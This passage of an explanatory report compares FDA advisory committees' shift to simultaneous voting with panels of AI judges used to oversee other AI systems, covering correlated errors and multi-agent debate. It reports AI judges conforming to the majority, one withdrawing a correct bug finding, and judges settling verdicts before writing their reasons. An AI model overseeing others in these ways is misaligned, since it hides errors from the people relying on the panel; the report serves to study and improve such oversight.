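Chan and Markou offer a different explanation for the fall in unanimity. A member who votes in turn can expect to learn from her colleagues' votes and explanations before she decides. In a simultaneous vote she can't, so she has more reason to ask questions during the discussion. Chan and Markou argue that these questions bring out more varied information, which makes a unanimous vote less likely.

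To test this, they used software that represents each word as a point in a 100-dimensional space, with words of similar meaning close together. The words in a transcript form a cloud, and they used its volume to measure how varied the information was. A committee that discussed heart rhythm, dosing errors and the design of the trial would have a larger cloud than one that discussed only heart rhythm.

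After the change, the spread of the words increased by an average of about 3.3% per dimension. It shrank slightly in the five dimensions that accounted for about 30% of the variation and grew in almost all the others. Members also directed more of their questions at one another (9.9% of all questions, up from 8.0%), and speaking time became more equal.

Chan and Markou then divided the fall in unanimity into two parts. They measured the effects on the log-odds of a unanimous vote, a scale on which such effects can be added:

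- The change in procedure raised the diversity measure by 3.287 points, and each point lowered the log-odds by 0.083. Multiplying the two gives a fall of 0.273 through discussion.
- A fall of 0.247 remained after they accounted for the diversity of the discussion. This part includes any reduction in copying.

The first part is 52.5% of the total. The second was not statistically significant, and Chan and Markou conclude that better discussion mattered more than independent voting.

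The evidence doesn't support that ranking. The two parts are almost the same size, and the second is so imprecise that the data are compatible with anything from no direct effect to one nearly three times the estimate (own arithmetic). The calculation also assumes that nothing else made discussions broader and votes more divided. A drug with many uncertain effects would do both, because the committee would have more to discuss and more to disagree about. Chan and Markou adjust for several signs of a difficult case, but they can't measure difficulty directly.

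The diversity measure shows that members used a slightly wider range of words, but not that they shared facts only one of them knew, which a group must do to solve a hidden profile. Besides changing the vote, the FDA's guidance told chairs to encourage a thorough discussion and ask all members for their views before the vote. Chairs who followed this advice would have made speaking time more equal and the discussion broader even if members' incentives had stayed the same.

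Newham and Midjord's estimate has a similar weakness. Their model represents what members know as private evidence and a shared starting belief, but does not include how the discussion produces either. If discussions improved after 2007, members voting simultaneously were better informed than those who had voted in turn, and the model could wrongly attribute some of this difference to copying.

The two accounts are compatible. The 9% is a share of all sequential votes, while the 52.5% is a share of the fall in unanimous votes. The reform could have both reduced copying and improved discussion. Under either account, an organizer should tell members at the start that they will vote simultaneously, so that they can prepare, and then make sure that everyone speaks before the vote.

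### Whether the recommendations improved

Chan and Markou also claim that the committees gave better advice after the change. They followed 215 new drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved, and looked for signs that the recommendation had been a mistake. One sign was that the drug later left the market for safety or efficacy reasons. The others involved boxed warnings, the strongest safety warnings the FDA requires on a drug's label.

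| What happened after approval | Committee voted in turn | Committee voted simultaneously |
|---|---|---|
| Drug left the market | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Drug approved without a boxed warning later received one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Drug approved with a boxed warning later received a stronger one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

All three rates fell even though the committees recommended a larger share of the drugs they evaluated, 72.1% after the change compared with 67.2% before it. Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions* quotes Chan, who teaches there, as saying that decisions made by simultaneous voting are "more than twice as effective."

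The withdrawal figures can't support such a strong claim. Only 11 drugs left the market, and chance would produce a difference at least this lopsided about 18% of the time. For first boxed warnings, chance would produce a difference as large as the one observed only about 0.2% of the time (own arithmetic).

Besides chance, time on the market could help explain the differences, because the earlier drugs had been on sale longer and their problems had more time to appear. Suppose the earlier drugs had been on the market for an average of 16 years when Chan and Markou collected their data, and the later ones for 7, a gap that matches the nine years between the midpoints of the two periods. If both groups faced the same risk each year, the earlier drugs' 8.6% withdrawal rate would correspond to about 3.9% for the later drugs, close to the 3.4% in the table. The rate of first boxed warnings would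 fall from 32.6% to about 16%, still well above 8.8% (own arithmetic). Unequal time could therefore explain nearly all of the difference in withdrawals and about two thirds of the difference in first warnings.

Chan and Markou tried to correct for this with a model that accounts for how long each drug had been on the market. They found no significant change in withdrawals or stronger warnings, though the estimated risk of stronger warnings was higher after the change. The estimated risk of a first boxed warning fell by about 94%. That result is statistically significant, but only 20 drugs received such a warning, and the model also adjusts for more than a dozen features of the meetings. The risk may well have fallen, but the size of the estimate is not credible.

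The FDA also required a boxed warning at approval more often for the later drugs (77 of 145, or 53%) than for the earlier ones (27 of 70, or 39%). If the FDA had become more cautious after the controversy over Vioxx, more of the risky drugs would have carried a warning from the start and so could not have received their first one later. Chan and Markou see the fall in later warnings as a sign that committees had become better at identifying risks. That is possible, but the FDA decides what goes on the label, and its staff may have improved instead.

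If some committees had continued to vote in turn, researchers could have compared them with the others over the same years to help separate these explanations. But all the committees switched at once, and the FDA made it harder around the same time for experts with financial conflicts to get permission to serve, among other changes. That restriction could have reduced mistaken approvals whether members voted in turn or simultaneously.

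To check their results, Chan and Markou adjusted for financial conflicts, looked only at the three years on either side of the change, compared meetings led by the same chair, and examined committees in which at least three quarters of the members had served before and after the change. These checks make the findings on unanimity and discussion more convincing. They can add less support to the claim about accuracy, because so few drugs left the market that a shorter period would include only a handful.

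The data also cannot show whether the committees rejected fewer good drugs. A drug that a committee turns down seldom reaches the market, so nobody finds out how it would have performed.

Newham and Midjord used their model to calculate how often a committee would reach the right assessment under each procedure. Simultaneous voting did better on average. Under sequential voting, members sometimes followed one another to the right answer and sometimes to the wrong one. The wrong runs were rare, but their harm outweighed the benefit of the right ones. This agrees with the theory of cascades, but it comes from a model rather than a count of correct recommendations.

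The FDA's experience is good evidence that simultaneous voting leads to fewer unanimous votes, but weak evidence that it leads to safer drugs. Simultaneous voting is still a sensible choice for most panels because it takes almost no extra effort and members can explain their votes immediately afterward.

### The later argument over whether to vote

By 2024, the debate at the FDA had moved from how committees should vote to whether they should vote at all. Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, disliked what he called the "gladiator vote" on individual products and preferred meetings about general problems in drug development, according to Citeline's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea*. Richard Pazdur, who directed the FDA's cancer center, was among those who opposed ending the votes.

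The FDA held a public listening session on its advisory committees in June 2024 and asked whether it should change the voting process to help the public understand its decisions. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, argued for keeping votes (CSPI, 2024), as did speakers from industry and universities. The Federation of American Scientists warned in *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* that removing votes could make the committees less able to evaluate complicated questions.

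Califf's preference is easier to defend for meetings about general problems, which often have no yes-or-no answer. If the FDA relied on discussion alone for a decision on a single drug, it would have to infer each member's opinion from what she said in front of her colleagues, and the members who spoke most would have the most influence on the summary. The summary might leave out a quiet member who disagreed. In a simultaneous vote, she has to answer before she knows whether anyone else agrees with her.

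## Choosing AI judges whose errors differ

Members of an FDA committee talk for hours before casting hidden votes, but AI judges can work alone throughout. The organizer sends each judge the case in its own request, which gives the panel full procedural independence with almost no effort. Separate requests do not make the judges' errors statistically independent, so the organizer also has to choose judges that tend to fail on different cases.

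### Why people use panels of AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that gives a verdict on another AI system's output, such as whether an answer is correct or which of two replies is better. It often has no answer key and relies on what it learned in training.

People use AI judges when there is too much output for experts to read. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) tested ten models on 300 patient records and gave each result four scores, which required over 10,000 judgments. Three models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored everything separately without knowing which model had produced which diagnosis, and the researchers averaged their scores. The AI judges generally agreed with 300 scores from expert panels but were consistently stricter.

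Early evaluations mostly used one large model as the judge. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed using several smaller models from different families instead. Across six datasets, their panel outperformed a single large judge at less than a seventh of the cost and was less biased toward models related to the judges. Many people then expected models from different companies to make different mistakes, which a vote would cancel out.

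### Separate judges, shared mistakes

Companies train their models on much of the same public text and with similar methods. If that text contains a common misconception, several models may learn it without communicating, just as separate reviewers can be misled by the same file.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. The models matched 60% of the time, whereas picking at random among the three wrong options would produce a match one time in three. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

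Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Some matches were hard to explain. For example, one model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

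Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also allows for accurate models agreeing simply because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, they would agree 65.3% of the time, either because both were right (0.8 × 0.8) or because both picked the same wrong option (0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3). If they agree 80% of the time instead, their similarity is 0.42 (own arithmetic). The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it also counts options that a model nearly chose.

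Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike, even in comparisons limited to models from different developers. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so question difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

AI judges may also favor models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the Llama model got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

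Kim and colleagues describe how a judge can mark another model's wrong answer correct because it would have given the same answer itself. An overseer panel should therefore include judges that differ from the system they oversee as well as from one another, or they may all approve its mistakes.

### The effective number of votes

To find out how much a panel loses through shared mistakes, an organizer can calculate its effective number of votes. She needs a set of cases with known answers, on which she marks every judge's verdict as right or wrong. For each pair of judges, she then calculates the correlation of their errors:

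φ = (*b* − *e*₁*e*₂) / √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁) × *e*₂(1 − *e*₂)).

Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the shares of cases that the first and second judges get wrong, and *b* is the share that both get wrong. If the errors are independent, *b* equals *e*₁*e*₂ and φ is zero. If the judges fail on exactly the same cases, φ is 1.

Suppose two judges are each wrong on 40 of 200 cases, and both are wrong on 20 of them. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 8. Then *b* is 0.10, *e*₁*e*₂ is 0.04, and φ is 0.06/0.16, or 0.375.

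With *k* judges and an average correlation of φ across all pairs, the effective number of votes is

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

The statistician Leslie Kish developed the formula for surveys. If *v* is the variance of one judge's right-or-wrong mark, the average of *n* independent marks has variance *v*/*n*. The average of *k* correlated marks has variance *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)/*k*, because each mark is correlated with the other *k* − 1. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *n* gives the formula.

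As *k* grows, *n* approaches 1/φ. If the average correlation is 0.4, no number of similar judges can provide more than 2.5 effective votes.

The effective number of votes describes how much information an average of the votes contains, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. The nine reviewers who shared a sometimes misleading file have an error correlation of 0.43 and about 2.0 effective votes. Yet their majority is right slightly more often than the majority of three independent reviewers with the same individual accuracy (own arithmetic).

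Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give a clearer example. Three advisers are all right on 50% of questions, exactly two are right on 30%, and none is right on 20%. Each adviser is right 70% of the time, and their error correlation is about 0.52. Their majority is right 80% of the time, compared with 78.4% if they were independent, because a correct adviser is never outvoted. Such patterns are unusual, but they are a reason to report the panel's measured accuracy next to its effective number of votes.

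### Nine judges from seven families

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. One hundred people had already labeled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

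The judges' average error correlation was 0.391. Nine judges therefore provided

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, while its best member, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. To estimate how well independent judges would have done, Kohli measured how often each judge gave each label at three levels of difficulty, then used those rates to simulate each judge's votes independently. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, so the real one fell 22 percentage points short.

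Three other tests gave similar results:

| Test | Effective votes out of nine | Panel accuracy | Best judge | Predicted accuracy if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI, the main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Other sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing between two explanations (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two AI replies (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

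RewardBench is the closest of the four to the work an overseer panel does. The judges were much more accurate on it than on the main test, but they provided fewer effective votes. So high accuracy doesn't show that a panel's remaining errors are independent.

Larger panels have the same problem. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 judges on the first three kinds of task and found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes by this measure. When they compared the spread of the judges' labels with the spread among 100 people, the 32 judges were equivalent to 2.3 to 3.75 people. A measure of how varied the judges' errors were gave 4.2 to 6.5. The effective number depends on what the panel is for, and the lower figures matter most to an organizer who wants a verdict of right or wrong.

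In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong mostly chose the same wrong option, so voting often didn't produce the right answer.

### What a unanimous verdict is worth

In Kohli's main test, all nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would all be right on about 3% of the pairs (own arithmetic). Kohli estimates that independent judges would be wrong about 0.02% of the time when they all agreed, rather than 9.1%. Correlation between judges therefore makes unanimous labels much more common, but also much weaker evidence that the label is right.

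Sasahara and colleagues simulated the same effect with 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. For every question, they drew one random number shared by all the advisers and a separate one for each adviser. An adviser was wrong if a weighted sum of the shared number and the adviser's own number exceeded a cutoff. The more weight the shared number had, the more often the advisers were wrong together.

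| Correlation between the advisers' sums | How often all 14 are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 question in 20 million |
| 0.2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 66 |

The correlations in the table apply to the underlying sums. A correlation of 0.5 in the table corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.32, below Kohli's 0.391. In this last case, all 14 advisers are right on about 20% of questions, so a unanimous verdict is right about 93% of the time (own arithmetic). That is close to what Kohli measured with real models.

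Repeated answers from one model may add little independent judgment. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, used panels of 16 votes to predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and measures which does better. Each panel's votes came from one model with one prompt, with the order of the two pages varied. The 16 votes were worth about as much as 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes.

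In a further run, the judge's votes were unanimous on 33 tests. An earlier run had also been unanimous on 31 of these, with the same verdict on each. Yet only 75.8% of the 33 verdicts were right, while always picking the new version of the page would have been right 93.9% of the time. A model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly, so repeating a question shows only whether its answer is stable.

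Dooskin's figures come from a company's paper about its own product, and they measure the correlation between judges' votes instead of their errors. On most tasks, this would make good judges look dependent, because judges who are all correct also agree. It matters less here because the judges predicted the winner only slightly better than chance, so most of their agreement can't have come from being correct.

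### Whether human judges are more independent

Kohli reports 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human annotators on the three tasks with human labels, roughly twice the figure for the AI judges. Kohli simulated the panels of ten annotators by drawing ten labels at random for each item from the 100 that people had given. With nine annotators instead of ten, the range would be about 3.9 to 5.5 (own arithmetic).

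The scoring gives people a larger advantage. The test counted whatever most of the 100 annotators said as the right answer, so people could never be collectively wrong, as the AI judges could. If 60 annotators made the same mistake, it would become the correct label, and the 40 who avoided it would be marked wrong.

Dooskin compared people's predictions with the actual results of 50 A/B tests. Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience did no better than chance, but they agreed so often that their votes were equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones. They seem to have shared professional beliefs about what makes a good web page. Fifty tests is a small sample, and their results may be unusually hard to predict. Still, the finding is a reason to measure the errors of human panel members too, instead of assuming that adding people will make a panel independent.

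### Measuring a panel before relying on it

The organizer should use labeled cases that resemble the panel's real work, since error correlations measured on general-knowledge questions may not hold for safety reviews. The labels need to come from a test, a later event or careful expert checking. If another AI model supplied them, its mistakes would count as right answers, and judges that share those mistakes would look more accurate than they are.

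Kohli's estimates became stable at about 200 to 300 cases, but those judges were wrong about a third of the time, so 200 cases contained about 65 errors for each judge. If judges are wrong only 5% of the time, an organizer needs about 1,300 cases to see as many errors (own arithmetic). She can get that many errors from fewer cases by including more difficult ones, but the correlation will then describe the difficult cases and not the whole workload.

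Kohli recommends caution if the effective number of votes is less than half the number of judges. This rule is too lenient for small panels. Three judges with an error correlation of 0.391 provide 1.68 effective votes and pass, while nine judges with the same correlation fail despite providing more information, at 2.18 effective votes. An organizer should instead consider the effective number itself and whether another judge would raise it.

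If labeled cases are scarce, Sasahara and colleagues suggest checking how often the panel splits with at least two judges on each side. On a two-option question, nine independent judges who are each right 70% of the time would split this way about 80% of the time (own arithmetic). If they split only 40% of the time, their errors may be correlated. A mix of easy and hard cases or differences in the judges' skill can also lower the rate, so this check can prompt a proper measurement of error correlation but can't replace it.

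It also shows why frequent agreement is a poor reason to choose a set of judges. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, but at least two advisers will still dissent on about 61% of questions.

### Finding judges that fail differently

Coming from different companies is only a weak sign that two AI judges will make different errors. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same family had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lowest correlation that Kohli reports was 0.16, between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout.

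Choosing members by their measured errors works better. All possible groups of five from the nine judges averaged 1.96 effective votes, but the best group had 2.17, almost as many as the full panel. The best group of three had 1.95. An organizer with a limited budget could therefore get nearly as much information from a few well-chosen judges as from all nine.

The most accurate judges often don't make the most accurate panel. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 models and replaced at most two. On the four datasets they tried, the best replacements increased the variety of the panel's errors by 25% to 56% and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The models they removed ranked in the top six individually and the replacements ranked 15th or lower, but the replacements helped because the stronger models had been repeating each other's errors.

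Li and colleagues selected and scored these panels on the same cases, so the gains may shrink on new ones. An organizer can guard against this by using half of her labeled cases to choose the members and the other half to test the panel.

Changing the instructions seems to do much less. When Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or added randomness to the answers, the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. But every judge received the same change, so these tests can't show whether giving each judge a different prompt would help. Dooskin tried mixing votes from two prompts and, separately, from two models. Neither mixture did noticeably better than a panel with a single model and prompt. Li and colleagues changed the order of the options for one judge at a time. Some answers changed, but they remained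 more correlated with the other judges' answers than they would have if the changes had been random.

A more promising approach is to give judges different evidence. If a panel is checking a program written by an AI system, one judge could read the code, another could examine the results of running it, and a third could compare it with the original request. A misleading comment in the code would reach only one of them directly. None of these studies tested such a panel, and each judge might be less accurate because it sees less. The panel would also need a final stage to combine the evidence, since separate votes can't solve a hidden profile.

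### How much the results should discourage an organizer

A panel can still be useful if nobody knows which judge is best. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average and the panel was right 72.0% of the time, so the panel did 4.5 percentage points better than a judge picked at random would on average (own arithmetic). The comparison with the best judge is slightly unfair to the panel, because Kohli identified that judge using the same answers that measured its accuracy. But an organizer who has labeled cases can also identify a strong judge, and should use a panel only if it beats that judge on cases that weren't used to choose between them.

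The difficulty of some cases explains only part of why judges fail together. Kohli tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among cases of similar difficulty, which left an average correlation of only 0.060. At that level, nine judges would provide about 6.1 effective votes instead of 2.18 (own arithmetic). Using finer levels of difficulty explained more of the accuracy shortfall but still left 66% to 87% of it unexplained.

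However, Kohli defined difficulty by how much people disagreed. A sentence that is easy for people but confuses every language model would count as easy, so difficulty for the models may explain more than these figures suggest. This matters more for understanding the cause than for deciding how far to trust a vote. If all nine judges fail on a case because it is hard, their agreement is still misleading.

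A more serious limitation is that these studies tested older models. Kohli's panel included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models that Kim et al. and Goel et al. studied were even older. Today's strongest models make fewer mistakes, and nobody can infer from these studies how correlated their errors are. More accurate models tend to share more errors, which is a reason to doubt that the problem will disappear by itself. An organizer should measure the correlation again whenever she replaces a judge with a newer version or the system the judges oversee changes.

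## Whether AI judges should see each other's verdicts

Since separate AI judges often make the same mistakes, an organizer might let them compare answers, so that a judge that has found an error can point it out to the rest. Researchers call the usual procedure multi-agent debate. It has four steps:

1. Each judge answers alone.
2. The organizer shows every judge the others' answers, usually with their reasons.
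3. Each judge answers again, and the organizer may repeat the exchange for several rounds.
4. The majority of the final answers becomes the panel's verdict.

The name is slightly misleading because nobody assigns the judges opposing sides. The procedure is closer to a Delphi study in which all participants read each other's answers.

### What one exchange does to disagreement

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) followed a panel of seven AI judges through a blind round and three rounds of exchange. Each judge came from a different provider, and the panel included GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The judges assessed whether 600 programs written by other AI models solved their problems correctly. Shu determined the correct verdicts by running each program against a full set of tests, which the judges never saw. In each exchange, every judge read the other six verdicts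 and up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, without names and in random order.

The table covers the 291 programs for which every judge gave a usable verdict in all four rounds.

| Round | Unanimous verdicts | Programs with a 4–3 split | Individual verdicts changed since the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 39.5% | 10 | – |
| After one exchange | 95.2% | 2 | 11.8% |
| After two | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% |
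| After three | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% |

The majority was right about 91.8% of the programs before the exchange and 92.4% after it. The difference is two programs, too small to distinguish from chance.

The panel's mistakes also became harder to spot. In the blind round, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three exchanges, the majority was wrong about 22 programs, and no judge dissented on any of them. Shu concludes that debate destroyed a useful warning signal, but dissent was only a weak sign of error on these programs. The blind panel was wrong on 9% of its split votes and 7% of its unanimous ones (this report's calculation). Narrow splits were a much stronger sign of error. Across all 600 programs, the blind majority was right on 65.3% of the 4–3 splits and 85.5% of the other votes.

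Shu also tested whether an outside check could correct the panel. For each program, he ran a fifth of the tests and counted the result as a vote of "correct" or "incorrect." He then replaced each of the seven judges' votes with this one, one at a time, for 291 × 7 = 2,037 substitutions per round. Replacing one vote can change the majority only if the split is 4–3. Before the exchange, eight substitutions changed the result, each time to the right answer, but none did after any of the exchanges.

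The eight corrections involve only two programs, because replacing any one of the four majority judges reversed the verdict on each program. The experiment therefore shows clearly that agreement blocks this kind of correction, but it provides little evidence of how many errors an organizer would miss.

### A second look without colleagues

The dissenting judges may have given in. In the first exchange, 96.3% of changed verdicts moved toward the majority of the other six judges. One judge that had correctly found a bug withdrew its objection, writing that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

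Shu's control conditions complicate this explanation. He started again from the blind verdicts and repeated the first exchange with different information. The blind verdicts were unanimous on 43.2% of the 280 programs usable in every condition.

| What each judge saw before answering again | Unanimous afterward | Share of the full exchange's rise |
|---|---|---|
| The others' verdicts and reasons | 93.9% | 100% |
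| The others' verdicts only | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Nothing from the others, only a request for a second careful look | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% | 69% |

(The unanimity figures in the first two rows are own arithmetic from Shu's shares.)

Most of the agreement would have formed even if the judges had never seen each other's work. Seeing the other verdicts raised unanimity by about six percentage points, and seeing the reasons raised it by about four more. The experiment doesn't show why judges converge on their own. They may correct the same hasty mistakes, or being asked to look again may push them all toward the same default answer.

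Judges converge even without seeing each other's verdicts, and converging judges mostly move toward the majority, so the 96.3% is also weaker evidence that they influence one another. Shu found that 89.5% of changed verdicts in the random-verdict condition moved toward the random majority, and took this as evidence that judges follow whatever they see. But each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct," so about 99% of the majorities shown were for "correct," excluding ties (own arithmetic). A general drift toward "correct" would have produced a similar figure. Compared with a second look alone, seeing real verdicts left the panel more unanimous and seeing random verdicts left it less so, which is better evidence that judges respond to one another.

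*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated reconsideration from conformity for individual judges. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, the researchers asked each copy to answer again under three separate conditions. The copies changed their answers 37.0% of the time when they saw nothing from the others, 46.9% when they saw the others' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the others' reasoning.

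To measure conformity, Hao and colleagues looked only at answers the model had kept when it reconsidered them alone. The model changed 29.3% of these to another copy's answer after seeing what the others had chosen. Without the solitary condition, a researcher might have attributed the whole 46.9% to conformity.

These rates depend heavily on the request and the model. In a further test, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when the researchers asked it to answer again, and 16.7% when they asked it to reconsider. On the main set of questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers without seeing any other answers, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%.

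Asking each AI judge to double-check its work can remove much of a panel's disagreement, even if the judges never communicate. The organizer should therefore save the initial votes before any second pass, not just before the judges see each other's verdicts.

### The programs that dropped out

Shu's main results leave out more than half of the original 600 programs. If the software could not read a verdict in any judge's response, Shu dropped that program from then on. This left 323 programs after the first exchange, 300 after the second and 291 after the third.

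The missing programs tended to be the more difficult ones. Among the 277 that dropped out in the first exchange, 31.1% had started with a 4–3 split, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. The blind majority had been right about 70.8% of the dropped programs and 92.0% of the others.

Shu followed the same programs before and after the exchange. Comparing all 600 blind verdicts with the surviving verdicts after the exchange would have overstated the rise in unanimity by about 13 percentage points. But his comparison can't show what an exchange does to the hardest cases, where an argument has the most room to help or harm. The blind panel split 4–3 on 98 programs, and only 10 of those are among the 291 he followed.

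One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 first-round losses. When Shu removed it and followed the other six, unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% after one exchange. But that analysis covered only 298 programs, so it doesn't recover most of the missing evidence.

A smaller test on 141 mathematics problems gave a similar result. One exchange raised unanimity from 73.8% to 97.2%, and the number of unanimous wrong answers from one to seven. Anyone running an AI panel should count unreadable responses as well as votes, since a case where a judge fails to produce a verdict may need a person's attention.

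### More agreement on wrong answers

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, compared debate with solitary reflection on a wider range of questions. They tested three small open models on 2,400 questions about knowledge and reasoning, moral judgment, and safety. Each panel had three copies of one model. In debate, the copies read one another's responses between rounds. In reflection, each copy answered the same number of times but saw only its own previous response.

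After three rounds, debate had raised accuracy slightly above that of the initial majority vote but had produced more unanimous wrong answers than reflection did. These comparisons cover questions with a known answer and a usable response from every copy.

| Model | Accuracy compared with the initial vote | Unanimous wrong answers compared with reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 points | +3.1 points |
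| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.5 points (inconclusive) | +7.4 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.2 points | +3.6 points |

When a panel started with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous, it chose the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. In longer, 12-round runs, about 94% to 99% of the panels that initially disagreed became unanimous under debate, compared with about 36% under reflection. By then, three debating copies provided only 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes, while three reflecting copies provided 1.70 to 2.10.

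Reflection produced much less agreement here than in Shu's experiment, where having judges reconsider once on their own made at least 71% of the initially split panels unanimous (my calculation). The tasks, models and instructions all differed, so an organizer can't assume either result will apply to her panel.

Batra and colleagues also tested whether a model's written reasoning had led it to change its answer. They took responses in which the model had changed its answer, removed all the reasoning from that round, and made the model answer immediately. If the model still gave its changed answer, the change was already fixed before it wrote any reasoning.

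| Model | Changes already fixed in debate | Changes already fixed in reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

The models may still have used the arguments rather than just copying the answers, because a model processes its colleagues' reasoning as it reads, before it writes anything. When the researchers showed Qwen either the answers alone or the reasoning alone, the reasoning had about twice as much influence.

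The organizer of a human panel can ask members why they changed their minds and discount votes that changed without a reason. This check is less reliable with AI judges, because an AI judge will usually give a reason but may have settled on its new verdict before writing it.

### The gain from voting and the gain from talking

Researchers often compare a debating panel with one model answering once. If the panel does better, the improvement may come from the debate, from counting several votes, or from giving the models more time. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) mathematically analyzes the difference between voting and debating.

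In their model, each judge revises its belief after seeing the others' answers, and the probability it gives to the correct answer is a martingale. This means that its expected value after the next round equals its current value:

E[*p* after the next round, given everything so far] = *p* now.

A judge at 70% may move up to 90% or down to 50%, but the average change is zero. Since the exchange does not improve the judges' average accuracy, Choi and colleagues attribute the panel's main gain to majority voting.

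Sharing verdicts can make a panel less accurate even when it leaves individual accuracy unchanged. Suppose three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, so their majority is right 78.4% of the time. Each then copies the answer of a randomly chosen panel member, possibly itself. The average judge is still right 70% of the time, but the majority is right only 71.9% of the time, so the panel loses most of the benefit of voting (own arithmetic).

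The theorem depends on the model's assumption about how judges update their beliefs. If a judge can tell a sound argument from a bad one, its belief should move toward the truth on average. Choi and colleagues also consider a more general case in which expected beliefs do change, so experiments are needed to find out whether real judges gain from talking to each other.

Hao and colleagues come closest to separating the possible sources of improvement for one panel:

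| Procedure | Accuracy on all 4,900 questions | Average tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of GPT-4o | 75.13% | 700 |
| Majority of five blind answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Majority after a solitary second look | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Majority after seeing answers and reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

The cost of running a model depends largely on tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes. The full exchange cost 57% more than having the judges take a second look alone, and it was no more accurate. Both improved on the initial vote by 1.1 points, so comparing the exchange only with that vote would have made discussion seem responsible for the gain.

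The exchange helped individual copies. On the questions where they had disagreed, their average accuracy was 45.9% after seeing the others' reasoning and 42.2% after a second look alone. But compared with the second look, the full exchange corrected 107 of the panel's wrong majority answers and made 107 correct ones wrong.

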